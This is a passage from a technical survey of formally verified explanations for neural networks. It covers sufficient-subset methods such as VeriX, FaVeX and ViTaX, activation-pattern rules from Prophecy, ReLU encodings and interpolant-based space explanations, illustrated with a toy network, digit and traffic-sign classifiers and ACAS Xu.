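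| Method | Pixels, digits | Time, digits | Pixels, signs | Time, signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 181 | 175 s | 357 | 854 s |
| VeriX, random order | 294 | 157 s | 384 | 814 s |
| Anchors | 495 | 13 s | 558 | 26 s |
| LIME | 433 | 9 s | 453 | 8 s |

VeriX kept the fewest pixels, but the comparison is uneven because its explanations only have to withstand small changes. Wu and colleagues gave Anchors a much harder test, replacing the background of each explanation with other images from the same dataset. After 1,000 replacements per explanation, only 37 of 100 digit explanations and 15 of 100 sign explanations had preserved the prediction every time. Wu and colleagues did not run this test on VeriX's explanations.

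*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) provides a better comparison, since its definition of sufficiency also limits how far the other pixels can move. In its tests, Anchors' explanations were sufficient for 25 percent of digits, 17 percent of traffic signs and 3 percent of CIFAR-10 photographs, so sampling evidently misses many inputs that change the prediction.

VeriX sometimes keeps pixels that a person would not choose. Its explanation for a handwritten 2 includes parts of the black background as well as the white stroke. Wu and colleagues suggest that some of these background pixels must be black for the network to rule out a 0 or a 3. For a handwritten 1, they used the saved counterexamples to mark which pixels rule out an 8, a 5 and a 2.

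VeriX has also been applied to a network that estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centerline, using images from a camera on its wing. This network outputs a number, so an explanation must keep the estimate within a tolerance δ of its original value. The explanations contained much of the centerline, as expected, but some also contained an empty area of pavement at the bottom of the image, where the absence of a line also gives the network information about the aircraft's position.

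VeriX explains whatever label the network gives, right or wrong, so an engineer could run it on a robustness counterexample. Suppose a verifier has altered an image of a 0 until the network labels it as a 6. VeriX can find a set of pixels that forces the label 6 and therefore the violation. A smaller set may be enough to force the violation, however, because any label other than 0 would violate the property. To explain the violation itself, the engineer would have to change VeriX's check to test whether the network could label the image 0, and let the pixels outside the set vary within the property's region around the original image.

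### Reducing the number and cost of checks

The deletion algorithm needs a separate verification check for each feature, or 784 checks for an MNIST image. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces VeriX+, an improved version that tests pixels in batches. If one check shows that a whole batch can be free at once, its pixels need no further checks. Otherwise, VeriX+ divides the batch in half and tries again. This gives the same explanation as testing the pixels one by one in the same order. It saves time when many consecutive pixels are irrelevant, but takes more checks if nearly all of them are needed.

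VeriX+ also improves the order in which it checks pixels. For each pixel, it computes a lower bound on the predicted label's score when only that pixel can vary by ε, then checks the pixels with the highest bounds first. Unlike VeriX's ranking, this one takes into account how much the pixels can vary in the actual check.

A check on a ten-label classifier can require nine queries, one for each label that might overtake the predicted one. VeriX+ starts with the label that has the second-highest score, because it is the most likely to overtake the prediction. If it can, the pixel has to stay in the explanation and the other queries are unnecessary. Explaining a robustness violation should need only one query per check, because the outcome changes only if the original label regains the highest score.

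Together, these improvements made explanations up to 38 percent smaller on traffic signs and reduced the time to generate them by up to 90 percent on digits. Wu and colleagues also found that explanation size helps to detect wrong predictions and inputs unlike the training data.

Bassan and colleagues reduce the computation each check needs by making the network smaller. Their method merges neurons that behave similarly and computes a range for each output that is wide enough to cover the error from merging. If the predicted label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest, the set of fixed features is sufficient for the original network too.

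They illustrate this with a small network that takes three inputs between 0 and 1 and assigns (0, 1, 1) to class 2. The example simplifies how the ranges are calculated.

| Fixed features | Network | Score of class 1 | Score of class 2 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | three neurons merged | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | sufficient |
| 3 | three neurons merged | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | undecided |
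| 3 | two neurons merged | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | sufficient |

In the second row the ranges overlap, but the merging alone may cause this. The method therefore takes an input that seems to change the prediction and runs it through the original network. If the prediction changes there too, the feature has to stay. If it doesn't, the counterexample is spurious, and the method separates some of the merged neurons and repeats the check.

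Given enough time, this method produces the same explanation as the ordinary deletion algorithm. It reduced the average time from 208 to 122 seconds for digits, and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours for traffic signs. When Bassan and colleagues stopped both methods after 100 seconds on digits, the explanations contained 204 pixels on average with merging and 409 without it. Every intermediate explanation is sufficient, so a user can stop early and still have a valid one.

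### FaVeX and networks with 230,000 ReLUs

VeriX keeps a feature when the check on it times out, because the feature may be needed. The explanation remains sufficient but can become much larger. When Wu and colleagues replaced Marabou's complete search with an incomplete method, the average explanation for a digit grew from 181 to 331 pixels.

On large networks, this can happen with every pixel the explanation keeps. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) reports that earlier methods could guarantee minimal explanations only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. De Palma et al. applied the standard definition to networks with about 230,000 ReLUs, allowing 60 seconds per check. After hours on each image, they had not found a counterexample for any pixel the explanation kept.

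Their tool, FaVeX, can instead sort the features into three groups. It labels a feature "invariant" if the verifier proves that the feature can be left free, "counterfactual" if the verifier finds a counterexample, and "unknown" if time runs out. Unknown features remain free during later checks. This gives the verifier a larger region to search, so it finds counterexamples more easily.

| Images and treatment of timeouts | Pixels with a counterexample | Undecided pixels | Time per image |
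|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, undecided pixels fixed | 0 | 452 | 4.0 hours |
| Digits, undecided pixels free | 207 | 249 | 1.2 hours |
| Photographs, undecided pixels fixed | 0 | 731 | 7.1 hours |
| Photographs, undecided pixels free | 467 | 266 | 1.8 hours |

These averages cover only three images from each dataset. The method can run on networks of this size, but the explanations are still large. For the digits, the counterfactual and unknown pixels together make up more than half of the image.

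The counterfactual label also doesn't prove that a pixel is needed when the unknown pixels are fixed, because the pixel's counterexample may depend on changes to them. De Palma and colleagues show this with a nine-feature network trained on breast cancer data. The standard method kept features 6, 7 and 9 and proved that feature 8 could be free. FaVeX, using its own definition, put feature 7 in the unknown group and then found a counterexample for feature 8, so feature 8 became part of the explanation. De Palma and colleagues consider such explanations more informative because they separate features with a demonstrated effect from those that only caused a timeout.

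FaVeX is also faster under the standard definition, by up to 16 times on networks with 100 ReLUs. Much of the speedup comes from how it searches for counterexamples. Consecutive checks differ by only one feature, so FaVeX starts each check from the input that came closest to changing the prediction in the previous one and varies only the new feature. It also reuses the verifier's earlier splits instead of starting each search from scratch.

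### Explanations aimed at one dangerous label

VeriX keeps a pixel in its explanation if changing it could lead to any other label, even a harmless one. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue that this hides important differences in risk. Mistaking a stop sign for "no passing" is less dangerous than mistaking it for a 60 km/h speed limit. If the network makes the "no passing" mistake more easily, the explanation will mostly be about that mistake.

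The user of the tool ViTaX names a dangerous label, and ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect that label's score. It then uses binary search to find the longest list of pixels, starting from the top of the ranking, that can all change by up to ε without the dangerous label scoring higher than the correct one. This takes about ten checks for an MNIST image. For a "straight ahead" sign with "turn right" as the dangerous label, ViTaX selected pixels on the side of the arrow where the head of a right-turn arrow would be.

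ViTaX guarantees that the prediction can't change to the target label when the selected pixels change and the others stay fixed. These pixels are not a sufficient subset, which guarantees the outcome when its own features stay fixed and the others change.

This makes the reported sizes hard to compare. A small sufficient subset is a strong result because it leaves many features free, while a small ViTaX set is a weak guarantee because it covers changes to only a few pixels. On traffic signs, ViTaX selected 31 pixels on average in 47 seconds, while VeriX selected 765 in about 26 minutes. Wang and colleagues also fixed the selected pixels and replaced the rest with pixels from images of the target label. On traffic signs, the network predicted a label other than the target in 70 percent of trials with ViTaX's selections, compared with 93 percent with VeriX's.

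ViTaX was built to show how well a correct prediction resists one particular mistake. It doesn't explain a violation that has already occurred, but the deletion algorithm could also be limited to a single wrong label. For a stop sign that the network classifies correctly, the algorithm would check only whether the label could change to "60 km/h". The resulting subset would rule out that mistake, but not necessarily others.

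### Explaining a sequence of actions

Many networks control a machine, so each decision affects the inputs to the next. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) extends sufficient subsets to such systems. An explanation is a set of features for each step, and fixing these features forces the network to choose the same sequence of actions.

The rules that connect one step to the next can make some features redundant. Suppose a sensor reading determines the action and never changes. Fixing it at the first step also fixes it at the second, so the second step needs no features of its own. Separate explanations of the two steps would each include the reading.

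The most direct method links one copy of the network for each step and explains the whole sequence at once, but the verification problem quickly becomes very large. Bassan and colleagues propose working one step at a time, keeping all later steps fixed while removing features from the current one. If any action changes, the current step's action must change first, so each check needs only one copy of the network.

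They also developed a backward method to find the smallest possible explanation. It collects small sets of features that could alter an action if changed, and traces each set back through earlier steps to check whether the change could really occur. Every explanation must contain at least one feature from each of these sets, so the smallest selection that does this is the smallest explanation.

They tested these methods on GridWorld, a simulation in which an agent moves around obstacles to a target. The network had eight inputs, including the agent's coordinates and obstacle sensor readings, and the sequences had up to 14 steps.

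| Method | Guarantee | Average size | Average time | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All steps at once | minimal | 33 | 304 s | 98% |
| Each step separately | sufficient | 34 | 1 s | 99.9% |
| Step by step | minimal | 18 | 1 s | 99.7% |
| All steps at once | smallest | 14 | 405 s | 29.8% |
| Step by step | smallest | 7 | 1,396 s | 17.9% |
| Backward | smallest | 7 | 39 s | 99.7% |

The averages include only the sequences that each method solved within its time limit. In one eight-step sequence, five of the 64 input values were enough to force the agent's entire path. These values were some of its location readings at the start and one sensor reading at the sixth step. Bassan and colleagues also tested the controller of a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, and got similar results.

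The near collisions that Bak and Tran found in ACAS Xu are also sequences, but explaining them this way would be much harder because they can involve dozens of advisories. An explanation of the failure itself would have to use the near collision as the outcome, rather than the same advice at every step, since slightly different advice might lead to the same near collision.

### Different orders, different explanations

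As with minimal cores, the subset that the deletion algorithm returns can depend on the order in which it tries to remove features. In Ignatiev and colleagues' example with the integers 3 and 2, the algorithm frees whichever integer it tries first and keeps the other. A user who sees only "the second integer is 2" might wrongly conclude that the first one doesn't matter.

Minimal explanations can differ greatly in size. In the GridWorld tests, two methods that guarantee minimal explanations produced average sizes of 33 and 18, while the smallest explanations averaged 7. On digits, VeriX's explanations averaged 294 pixels when it tried the pixels in random order and 181 when it tried the least influential ones first.

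Changing the order can change the size of the explanation, but the subset is always sufficient, and a good ranking usually makes it reasonably small. Ignatiev and colleagues describe a method for finding the smallest sufficient subset. It starts with the empty set and uses the verifier to search for a counterexample. At least one of the features that changed in each counterexample must be in the explanation, so the method proposes the smallest set that meets every such condition and checks again. For the toy violation, the counterexamples might be (0, 0.1, 0.4) and then (0.9, 1, 0.4), which show that x1 and x2 are both needed. In the worst case, the number of checks grows exponentially with the number of features, which makes the method impractical for most images.

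A method that needs less computation can identify the features that every explanation must contain. It checks each feature once, because a feature belongs to all sufficient subsets exactly when changing it alone can change the outcome. In the toy network, x1 and x2 both pass this check, so {x1, x2} is the only minimal explanation of the violation. If no feature passes, every feature is absent from at least one explanation.

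### How far the other features can move

The choice of ε can affect the explanation as much as the order does. Suppose the free features of the toy network can move only a limited distance from the counterexample (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), while staying between 0 and 1:

| Largest change allowed | Minimal explanations of the violation |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | the empty set, because y can't fall below 0.6 |
| 0.2 | {x1} or {x2}, because both must change to end the violation |
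| 1 | {x1, x2} |

All three rows are correct answers to different questions. VeriX has the same problem with images. In one test, Wu and colleagues found that every pixel of a handwritten 0 was irrelevant when ε was 1 percent. They acknowledge that choosing ε is difficult and suggest a color map showing how the explanation grows as ε increases.

This is less of a problem for violations, because the property specifies an input region within which the free features can vary. But a large region may include inputs that never occur in practice. A feature may then stay in the explanation only because some meaningless combination of the other features' values changes the outcome.

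### Exact values without relations

Even a well-chosen subset only lists features and their values. The subset "x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.1", for example, describes a single line through the cube of possible inputs, a small part of the failing region. It also doesn't show that the violation depends on the difference between x1 and x2. Showing that would take a formula that relates the two features.

An engineer could generalize the explanation by replacing the exact values with ranges and using the verifier to check whether every input in those ranges still causes the violation. For the toy network, this could give the failing box with x1 at least 0.9 and x2 at most 0.1. But ranges limit each feature separately, so the box would still miss violations in which x1 is below 0.9 but far enough above x2.

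## Rules over which neurons are on or off: property inference

The toy network's neuron h1 computes the difference between x1 and x2, so an explanation that refers to neurons could express this relation, which a list of feature values can't. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that generates such explanations as rules of the form "if neuron 17 is on and neuron 4 is off, the network labels the image as a 2", where "on" means active. The method, now a tool called Prophecy, mainly explains ordinary predictions, but it can also explain violations.

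### Input properties and layer properties

A rule consists of a pattern and an output condition. The pattern σ sets some neurons to on, sets others to off and leaves the rest open. If P is the output condition, the rule is valid when

for every input x that follows σ, the output f(x) satisfies P.

A pattern is minimal if removing the constraint on any one of its neurons would make the rule false. Its support is the number of inputs in a dataset that match it, so a rule with high support explains many cases.

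An *input property* is a rule whose pattern includes every earlier neuron that feeds into any neuron in the pattern. Once the earlier phases are fixed, each neuron receives a weighted sum of the inputs, so the pattern can be written as linear inequalities on the inputs. The inputs that follow the pattern therefore form a single convex region, like each polytope in the toy network's failing region.

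A *layer property* fixes the phases of neurons in only one layer. Neurons in earlier layers can be in any phase, so the rule covers a union of convex regions that may lie far apart. On handwritten digits, Gopinath and colleagues found that input properties grouped images that looked nearly alike, while layer properties grouped the same digit written in different ways.

### Relaxing the pattern of one input

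One algorithm starts from a single input and removes as much of its pattern as possible:

1. Record the phase of every neuron on the input.
2. Ask a verifier whether these phases guarantee the output condition. If they don't, add the output condition itself to the rule and stop.
3. Open all the neurons in the last hidden layer and ask again. If the rule still holds, leave them open and do the same with the layer before.
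4. When opening a layer breaks the rule, restore its phases and try to open its neurons one at a time.

This is close to the deletion algorithm for input features, but removing whole layers first saves many checks. An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so the algorithm needs at most 56 verifier calls instead of 300.

The paper's example is a network with two inputs, two classes and two hidden layers. The first hidden layer computes ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x1 + x2). On the input (1, −1), the first neuron is on, the second is off, and the network chooses class 1. Opening the second hidden layer doesn't affect the rule, but neither neuron in the first layer can be opened. On (4, 3), for instance, both are on and the network chooses class 2. The final rule is that the network chooses class 1 whenever x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0.

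### Learning rules from data

The second algorithm needs far fewer verifier calls. It runs the network on a large dataset and records the phases of the neurons in one layer and whether each output satisfies P. It then trains a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data according to whether a chosen neuron is on or off. Each path through the tree is a candidate rule. The algorithm discards any path that even one input in the data contradicts and sends the rest to the verifier, starting with the paths that have the highest support.

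If the verifier finds a counterexample to a candidate rule, the algorithm adds every phase in the layer that all the supporting inputs share. If the rule still fails, the algorithm copies the whole layer's phases from one supporting input. If that fails too, it drops the candidate.

Users can test the candidate rules on new data instead of checking them with a verifier. This is faster, but it only shows a pattern in the data and doesn't guarantee that the rules always hold.

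### Results on ACAS Xu and digits

Gopinath and colleagues tested both kinds of rule on N1,1, one of the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks, with 384,221 inputs, and on a small digit classifier with 100 neurons and 60,000 training images.

| Rules | Number | Inputs covered | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, a layer property for "clear of conflict" | 1 | about 109,000 | proved in 5 minutes, after strengthening |
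| ACAS Xu, input properties derived from it | 3,600 | 5,532 in total | all proved, in about a minute each |
| Digits, input properties | 22 | 1 to 3,904 each | checked by the verifier during relaxation |
| Digits, layer properties | 8 | 3,075 to 19,962 each | no proof rate given |

The layer property covers over a quarter of the ACAS Xu inputs, while the input properties cover about 1.5 inputs each on average. On digits, half of the input properties cover 19 images or fewer. The two highest coverage figures for the digit layer properties, 19,962 for label 0 and 18,735 for label 1, are puzzling because the training set contains only about 6,000 images of each digit.

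The proof rates cover only part of the results. The decision trees for ACAS Xu produced about 45,000 candidate layer properties, but the paper describes verifying only one. To prove it, Gopinath and colleagues had to fix at least 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. They also mention high-support input patterns that Reluplex couldn't prove within 12 hours, but don't say how many there were.

Support also depends heavily on the outcome. In the fifth layer, the most general candidate for "weak left" covered only 120 inputs. Violations are usually rare too, so rules about them may cover just as few inputs.

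For ACAS Xu, an engineer can read an input property as a set of ranges. In one proved case, the network advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is 39,688 to 60,760 feet away, almost exactly to the left, and flying in the opposite direction at 242 to 382 feet per second, while the ownship flies at 491 to 1,176 feet per second. This property is easy to picture, but it covers only a narrow set of encounters, because the relative heading has a single value and the bearing varies by about one degree.

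Gopinath and colleagues also looked for input values that guarantee a given pattern of on and off neurons. For one layer property, they found that when an intruder is 48,608 feet directly behind the ownship, at a relative heading of −2.83 radians, the network outputs "clear of conflict" whatever the speeds of the two aircraft. Domain experts confirmed that this property was valid and previously unknown.

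### Making the violation the output condition

To explain a violation, an engineer can use the forbidden output as P. For the toy network, P is y > 0.5, and the relaxation algorithm can start from the counterexample (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), where h1 is on and h2 is off.

The first check fails because the input (0.3, 0.1, 0.4) has the same phases but an output of only 0.2. One third of all inputs in the cube have these phases, and only 31 percent of those violate the property. The algorithm therefore returns the rule "h1 is on, h2 is off and y > 0.5".

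With these phases, y equals x1 − x2, so the rule amounts to two conditions on the inputs, x1 − x2 > 0.5 and x2 + x3 ≤ 1. The rule is therefore not circular, even though it includes the outcome it should explain. The two conditions describe the larger of the two polytopes in the failing region, and they include the relation between x1 and x2. The engineer would need a second counterexample, in which h2 is on, to find the smaller polytope.

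The decision tree does worse here. Suppose the data consists of two violating inputs, (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.2, 0.3), and two safe ones, (0.1, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.9). The tree separates them by h1, which is on for the violating inputs and off for the safe ones. The verifier refutes the candidate rule "if h1 is on, the property fails" with the counterexample (0.3, 0.1, 0.4). Adding the phase of h2 doesn't help, because h2 has the same phase on the counterexample as on the violating inputs, so the algorithm drops the candidate. The opposite rule, "if h1 is off, the property holds", is valid and covers half the cube. Phases alone can therefore explain why the toy network is safe on some inputs, but not why it fails on others.

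This is because a phase shows whether a neuron's z is above zero but not by how much, and a limit such as 0.5 depends on the amount. Phases may be better suited to explaining labels, which depend only on which score is highest. In the two-input example above, which has no biases, doubling both inputs doubles both scores and leaves the label unchanged.

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a newer version of the tool that also accepts thresholds other than zero. For the toy network, "h1 is above 0.5 and h2 is off" is a valid rule for the violation. The tool's proofs are limited, however, because the verifier checks only inputs whose pixels and neuron values stay within the ranges found in the supporting training images. If that check fails, the tool narrows it, eventually to a single training image, for which a proof is trivial.

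For a robustness violation, the engineer has to name a specific wrong label, because the relaxation algorithm requires the allowed outputs to form a convex set. The outputs labeled 6 form a convex set, but the outputs with any label except 0 generally don't.

There is some evidence that rules can help with real errors. In the 2019 paper, the researchers took an image of a 1 that the digit network had labeled as a 2 and used the image's pattern of on and off neurons to derive a range for each pixel. Every image within these ranges gets the same wrong label, so developers can generate more examples to study and use in retraining.

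Rules learned from data seem less reliable for errors. The 2025 paper applies Prophecy to CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions, using photographs of cars and trucks. The best rule for wrong answers used three of the 263,168 neuron values recorded for each image and had no exceptions in the training data. Among new images, only 36 percent of those that satisfied the rule were misclassified, and the rule caught only 8 percent of all errors. The researchers had fewer than 100 misclassified images, so the tree could easily find a combination of neurons that fit by chance.

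### Activation patterns as specifications

Verified rules can also help prove other properties. To show that every input in a region leads to "clear of conflict", Gopinath and colleagues first proved that a certain pattern in the fifth layer leads to "clear of conflict", then that every input in the region follows this pattern. For one ACAS Xu property, this reduced the total time from 31 minutes to 7.

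*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) goes further and makes the pattern of on and off neurons part of the property. A local robustness proof rarely applies to new images. But if most images of a 2 share a pattern, and a verifier proves that every input with this pattern gets the label 2, the proof also covers new images that have the pattern.

A pattern that fixes too many neurons as on or off is narrower than necessary. The basic algorithm in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts by fixing the neurons that have the same state in nearly all training examples of a class. It then frees them one at a time, allowing each to be either on or off, and keeps each change if the verifier can still prove the property.

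| Class | Neurons fixed, before and after | Test examples covered, before and after | Verifier calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer data, label 0 | 102 → 31 | 81.4% → 95.4% | 102 |
| Handwritten 0 | 751 → 480 | 71.5% → 98.8% | 751 |

A faster version opens random groups of neurons. For the handwritten 0, it needed only 33 calls and left 532 neurons fixed, and the resulting rule covered 93 percent of the test images. Local robustness regions with ε = 0.2 covered none.

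High coverage doesn't always mean the proof applies to all the covered images. If the verifier can't prove the property for every input with the pattern, the definition also accepts a proof limited to inputs near a reference image. Coverage can also be much lower than in the table. In one type of head-on encounter on ACAS Xu, the relaxed pattern covered about 32 percent of the region where the advice is "weak left".

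A deeper problem with using patterns as specifications is that they come from the network itself, whereas a specification should describe what the network ought to do. A proof based on these patterns shows that the network is consistent, but not that its labels are correct. For example, if an image of a 7 follows the pattern for 2, the proof guarantees that the network will label it as a 2.

### What "neuron 17 is on" means to a person

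The number 17 only gives a neuron's position in a layer, so it tells an engineer nothing unless it is linked to the input. Input properties provide this link through inequalities, which are readable when there are five physical inputs. For images, the 2019 paper shows the range of each pixel with two pictures, one with all pixels at their minimum and one with all at their maximum. The pictures show how far the image can vary, but not which part of it the network responds to.

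Feature-guided analysis extends Prophecy to rules that predict a human concept, such as a shadow or a pedestrian. People first mark which images contain the concept, and a decision tree then finds neuron conditions that predict it. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (Formica, Gregis and colleagues, 2025) repeats this work on two new datasets and compares the results with the original ones. In the table, precision is the share of images satisfying a rule that contain the concept, and recall is the share of images with the concept that satisfy the rule.

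| Images | Conditions per rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway centerlines (original study) | 3.5 | 77% | 62% |
| Driving scenes (original study) | 18.1 | 74% | 32% |
| Handwritten digits | 23.4 | 99.6% | 60% |
| Lymphoma tissue | 14.0 | 99.4% | 46% |

The high precision on the two new datasets is less impressive than it looks because their "concepts" are the networks' own labels or groups of them. "Circle", for example, means 0, 6, 8 or 9, yet its rule has 52 conditions and finds only 30 percent of these digits. Formica and colleagues think the rules are compact enough that engineers can probably interpret them, but they didn't test this with engineers.

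In *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis*, Formica, Zanenga and colleagues (2026) join up to ten rules with "or", so an image only has to follow one of them. This raised recall on digits by about 26 percentage points and lowered precision by less than one. But if the added rules are as long as the originals, the combined rule has more than 200 conditions.

Other researchers start from the neuron and look for what turns it on. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) does this for a language model by linking a neuron condition to a word if hiding that word switches the condition off. According to the paper, finding a general way to do this for other tasks is an open challenge.

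*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar test to images. It blurs larger and larger areas until the neuron condition switches off, then highlights the blurred area for a person to interpret. This is an experiment on each image rather than a proof, and the blur itself may affect the neuron.

A neuron can also respond to several unrelated things. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) describes neurons with logical combinations of concepts instead of a single name. One condition in *VisionLogic* covers both fox ears and church tops, perhaps because both are triangular. An engineer who knew this condition only as "fox ears" would misunderstand a rule that uses it to recognize a church.

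*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) lets engineers write properties in terms of named concepts rather than individual neurons and check them formally. It does this by mapping the network's internal values to those of CLIP, a model that has learned to associate images with words. How much a check shows about the concepts depends on how accurate the mapping is and how well CLIP represents them.

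*VisionLogic* tested its explanations in a study with 465 participants. They saw images with the network's answers and, in most groups, explanations, and then predicted the network's answers on new images. For huskies and wolves, where the task was to detect a bias, participants with *VisionLogic* explanations reached 91 percent accuracy in the last session, compared with 70 percent for those without explanations. For kit foxes and red foxes, where the task was to understand the network's failures, they reached 83 percent, compared with 84 percent without explanations. None of the other explanation methods in the study helped with the foxes either.

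## How the encoding of activations shapes the explanation: space explanations

The toy network's output is too high when x1 − x2 is large and x2 + x3 is not. Two inequalities can express this condition, but a list of feature values can't, and a list of neuron phases leaves out how large the difference must be. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik et al., 2025) describes a method that finds such inequalities automatically. The result is a space explanation, a formula over the inputs such that the network assigns a given class to every input satisfying it.

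The group, based mainly at the University of Lugano, built the method to explain ordinary classifications and tested it only on those. Applying it to a violation means changing the output condition from "the network chooses this class" to "the output breaks the property". In both cases, the explanation depends on how the solver's constraints represent each ReLU.

### Four ways to encode a ReLU

In the table, z is the neuron's input, h is its output, and l and u are the lower and upper bounds on z, with l < 0 < u. The sample is the input whose outcome needs explaining, here the counterexample (0.9, 0.1, 0.4). The last column shows the neuron h1, for which z = x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1.

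| Encoding | Constraints | For h1 |
|---|---|---|
| If-then-else | if z > 0 then h = z, else h = 0 | the same |
| Mixed-integer | h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a), where a is 0 or 1 | h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ a, h ≤ z + 1 − a |
| Triangle | h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l) | h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ (z + 1)/2 |
| Phase fixed at the sample | h = z if the neuron is active on the sample, h = 0 if it is inactive | h = z |

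The if-then-else and mixed-integer encodings are both exact. In the mixed-integer encoding, the variable a records the phase, and the constraints force h = z when a is 1 and h = 0 when a is 0. This encoding suits optimizers that accept whole-number variables, while the if-then-else encoding suits SMT solvers, which are logic solvers that can also do arithmetic.

The choice between exact encodings affects speed but not the guarantee. *Comparing Neural Network Encodings for Logic-based Explainability* (Carvalho, Oliveira and Rocha, 2025) compares the mixed-integer version in the table with a slightly larger one that uses implications. The comparison computed minimal sufficient subsets for predictions on 12 datasets, using networks with two hidden layers of 20 neurons. Explaining a prediction took about the same time with both encodings, but the smaller one was up to 18 percent faster to build.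 Building an encoding, which includes computing l and u for every neuron, took longer than explaining one prediction on 11 of the 12 datasets, but it only has to be done once per network.

The triangle encoding, which *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) credits to Ehlers (2017), is approximate. It allows every pair (z, h) in the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), although the real ReLU follows only the two lower sides. Letting a take any value between 0 and 1 in the mixed-integer encoding gives the same triangle. With this encoding, the solver no longer has to consider two cases per neuron. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) notes that a neuron whose bounds show that it is always active or always inactive needs no approximation.

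Fixing the phase also removes the two cases, but it leaves out some of the network's behavior, whereas the triangle adds behavior the network doesn't have.

### A violation that exists only in the encoding

A different property of the toy network is that y is at most 0.4 whenever x1 − x2 is at most 0.2. This is true because h1 can't exceed 0.2 on these inputs and h2 can only lower the output.

A solver that uses the triangle with bounds −1 and 1 can't prove the property. At x1 − x2 = 0.2, the triangle allows h1 to be as high as (0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.6. The solver may therefore return the input (0.5, 0.3, 0.4) with h1 = 0.6, h2 = 0 and y = 0.6. In the real network, h1 and y are both 0.2 on this input, so the counterexample is spurious.

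A tighter upper bound on z solves the problem. The property itself limits z to at most 0.2, so the solver can use u = 0.2 instead of u = 1. The upper side of the triangle then becomes h ≤ (z + 1)/6, which gives h1 ≤ 0.2 and proves the property.

A loose triangle can also make an explanation longer than necessary. With x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.1, the original violation persists for every value of x3, so a minimal explanation leaves x3 out. But at x3 = 1, the triangle with bounds −1 and 1 allows h2 to reach 0.55, although its true value is 0.1. The output then appears to fall as low as 0.25, so the violation seems to disappear and the deletion algorithm keeps x3.

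The longer explanation is still correct, since the triangle includes everything the real ReLU can do. To tell whether a feature is necessary, the program has to check the supposed change on the exact network. *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, a survey by Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues in the Lugano group, lists such extra checks as the drawback of using approximations.

### From one input to a formula

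Labbaf and colleagues use exact encodings and a technique called Craig interpolation. Suppose that two formulas, A and B, contradict each other. A Craig interpolant is a formula I with three properties:

- A implies I.
- I still contradicts B.
- I uses only variables that occur in both A and B.

Program verification uses interpolants to keep only the information that matters at a given point in a computation. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (Rümmer, 2026) gives the example of a loop that computes Fibonacci numbers with two variables, a and b, and must never return a negative number. After one pass through the loop, a and b are both 1. One interpolant at this point is b ≥ 1, which is less specific but still guarantees that the result isn't negative after the second pass.

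The contradictory query that gave a core for the toy violation can also be split into A and B. A fixes the inputs at (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), and B contains the input bounds, the network's equations and the requirement y ≤ 0.5. A and B share only the input variables, so their interpolant can't contain h1, h2 or y. The interpolant covers the counterexample because A implies it, and every other input it covers also violates the property because the interpolant contradicts B.

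The solver constructs the interpolant from its proof of the contradiction, which might run as follows:

1. If h1 is active and h2 is inactive, B requires x1 − x2 to be at most 0.5. In A it is 0.8.
2. If h2 is active, B requires x2 + x3 to be above 1. In A it is 0.5.
3. If h1 is inactive, B requires x1 − x2 to be at most 0. In A it is 0.8.

In each case, any limit between the two numbers separates A from B. Interpolation algorithms differ in where they put this limit. The ones that Labbaf and colleagues call "strong" keep it at A's value, "weak" ones move it to B's, and "mid" ones put it halfway between. The third case adds nothing to the result, because its limit on x1 − x2 is never stricter than the first case's.

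| Algorithm | Explanation of the toy violation | Share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | x1 − x2 ≥ 0.8 and x2 + x3 ≤ 0.5 | 0.9% |
| Mid | x1 − x2 ≥ 0.65 and x2 + x3 ≤ 0.75 | 3.9% |
| Weak | x1 − x2 > 0.5 and x2 + x3 ≤ 1 | 10.4% |

"Weak" refers to the logical strength of the formula: a weaker formula rules out fewer inputs, so it makes a more general explanation.

The explanation also depends on which proof the solver finds. In the second case, the solver could have based its proof on the output instead of the phase of h2. When both neurons are active, y equals x1 − 2·x2 − x3 + 1, so B requires x1 − 2·x2 − x3 to be at most −0.5, but in A it is 0.3. With this proof, the weak algorithm returns x1 − x2 > 0.5 and x1 − 2·x2 − x3 > −0.5, which together describe exactly the violating inputs.

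*Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences* (2020) had already used a statistical version of interpolants to explain neural networks, and it credits the philosophical idea of interpolants as explanations to Hintikka and Halonen. The Lugano version is purely logical, so its formulas hold without exception.

### Box, polytope and full set
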